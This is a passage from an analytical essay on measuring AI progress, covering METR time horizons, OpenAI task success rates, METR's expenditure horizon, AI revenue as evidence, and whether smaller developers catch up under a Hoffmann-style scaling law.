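The 50 per cent horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. The 80 per cent horizon hardly changes. Its exact values are not very reliable because it lies far outside the measured range, but in OpenAI's September data, agents also succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take roughly 15 minutes.

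This helps explain why Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees such slow progress. He uses the 80 per cent horizon on OpenAI's real tasks and finds that it grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart or the AI 2027 forecast would predict. He is right that a working week on a benchmark doesn't mean a working week of research. But a manager who can easily check an agent's work and discard half of it will have seen much faster progress than one who needs the agent to be right four times out of five.

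An average over many kinds of work can also rise without any improvement in the models. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If the agents received equal numbers of both, their overall success rate would be 52 per cent. If monitoring tasks then grew to 70 per cent of the total, the rate would rise to about 63 per cent.

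### From capability to money

An employer cares about what the work is worth. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent stops being cheaper than a person for the same improvement. Agents make the easy gains cheaply, but their returns then diminish faster than people's. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model quickly, six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5 per cent.

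For a forecaster, this measure has an advantage over a test score because it gives the stopping point in dollars. An employer with $1,000 to spend on the speedrun might do best to use an agent, while one with $10,000 would do better to switch to people at some point. The figures come from one unusual task, and METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

Spending on AI is a rough measure of how much people value it. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use rose by 62 per cent between September and October, to $2,400 at list prices. In a survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices to run its own models, and the trade in the survey was hypothetical.

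An AI company's revenue is a stricter test, because customers have to pay, but it also depends on things other than capability. Revenue is the number of customers multiplied by how much each one uses and the price per unit. It can double because a sales team signs up twice as many firms, or because existing customers connect an old model to their own software. It can also stay flat while models improve, if competition halves the price and use doubles. Fast revenue growth therefore shows that customers find AI worth buying, but it is weak evidence that returns to research or compute are rising.

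### Whether smaller developers catch up

If extra compute adds less and less, developers with little of it might not fall far behind. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at the same level and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Cheaper chips and better algorithms help both equally, giving them 3.9 times as much effective compute per dollar every year. With C as effective compute, each developer's loss is

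1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155),

a version of the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. The next table gives each developer's loss above the floor of 1.7. The last column shows how many years earlier the leader had reached the small developer's current level.

| Year | Small developer | Leader | Difference | Ratio | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
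| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 19 | 7.2 |

The difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, so Gundlach and colleagues expect smaller developers to approach the leader's performance. By year 15, the leader is spending about $195 billion a year on training for a loss 0.03 lower than theirs.

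The ratio and the time lag lead to the opposite conclusion. If errors on each step of a task fell in proportion to the loss above the floor, the leader could complete tasks 7 times as long as the small developer could in year 10, and 19 times as long in year 15. Nobody has shown that errors follow the loss this closely. In this example, small developers catch up if value depends on the difference in loss, but fall further behind if it depends on the length of tasks a model can finish.

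Gundlach and colleagues partly recognise this. In their model of tasks that require several correct answers in a row, the leader keeps its advantage longer when more answers are required. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model skills that are not in human text, whereas the formula describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of text.

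They have a stronger case for people who use models than for those who train them. By their most conservative estimate, each year a fixed price buys the use of a model that is effectively nine times larger, so a user with a small budget can soon run a model close to the best. On MMLU-Pro, they found that models costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens quickly closed the gap with the best models at any price. Some of this is probably saturation, since the best models had little room left to improve on that test. When they compared models by size instead, the gap stayed constant or grew, and they called the data inconclusive.

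Open models, which anyone can download and run, would be a poor direct test, because companies with large and growing budgets train many of them, while the paper's small developer never spends more than $1,000. Measuring how many months open models trail the leaders would still be useful, because the lag doesn't depend on the scale of the metric. Suppose open models stay eight months behind and time horizons double every four months. When the leader can manage a four-hour task, open models can manage one hour, and when it can manage 40 hours, they can manage 10. The lag is eight months in both cases, even though the gap in hours has grown from 3 to 30 and the gap in scores on an old benchmark may have vanished.
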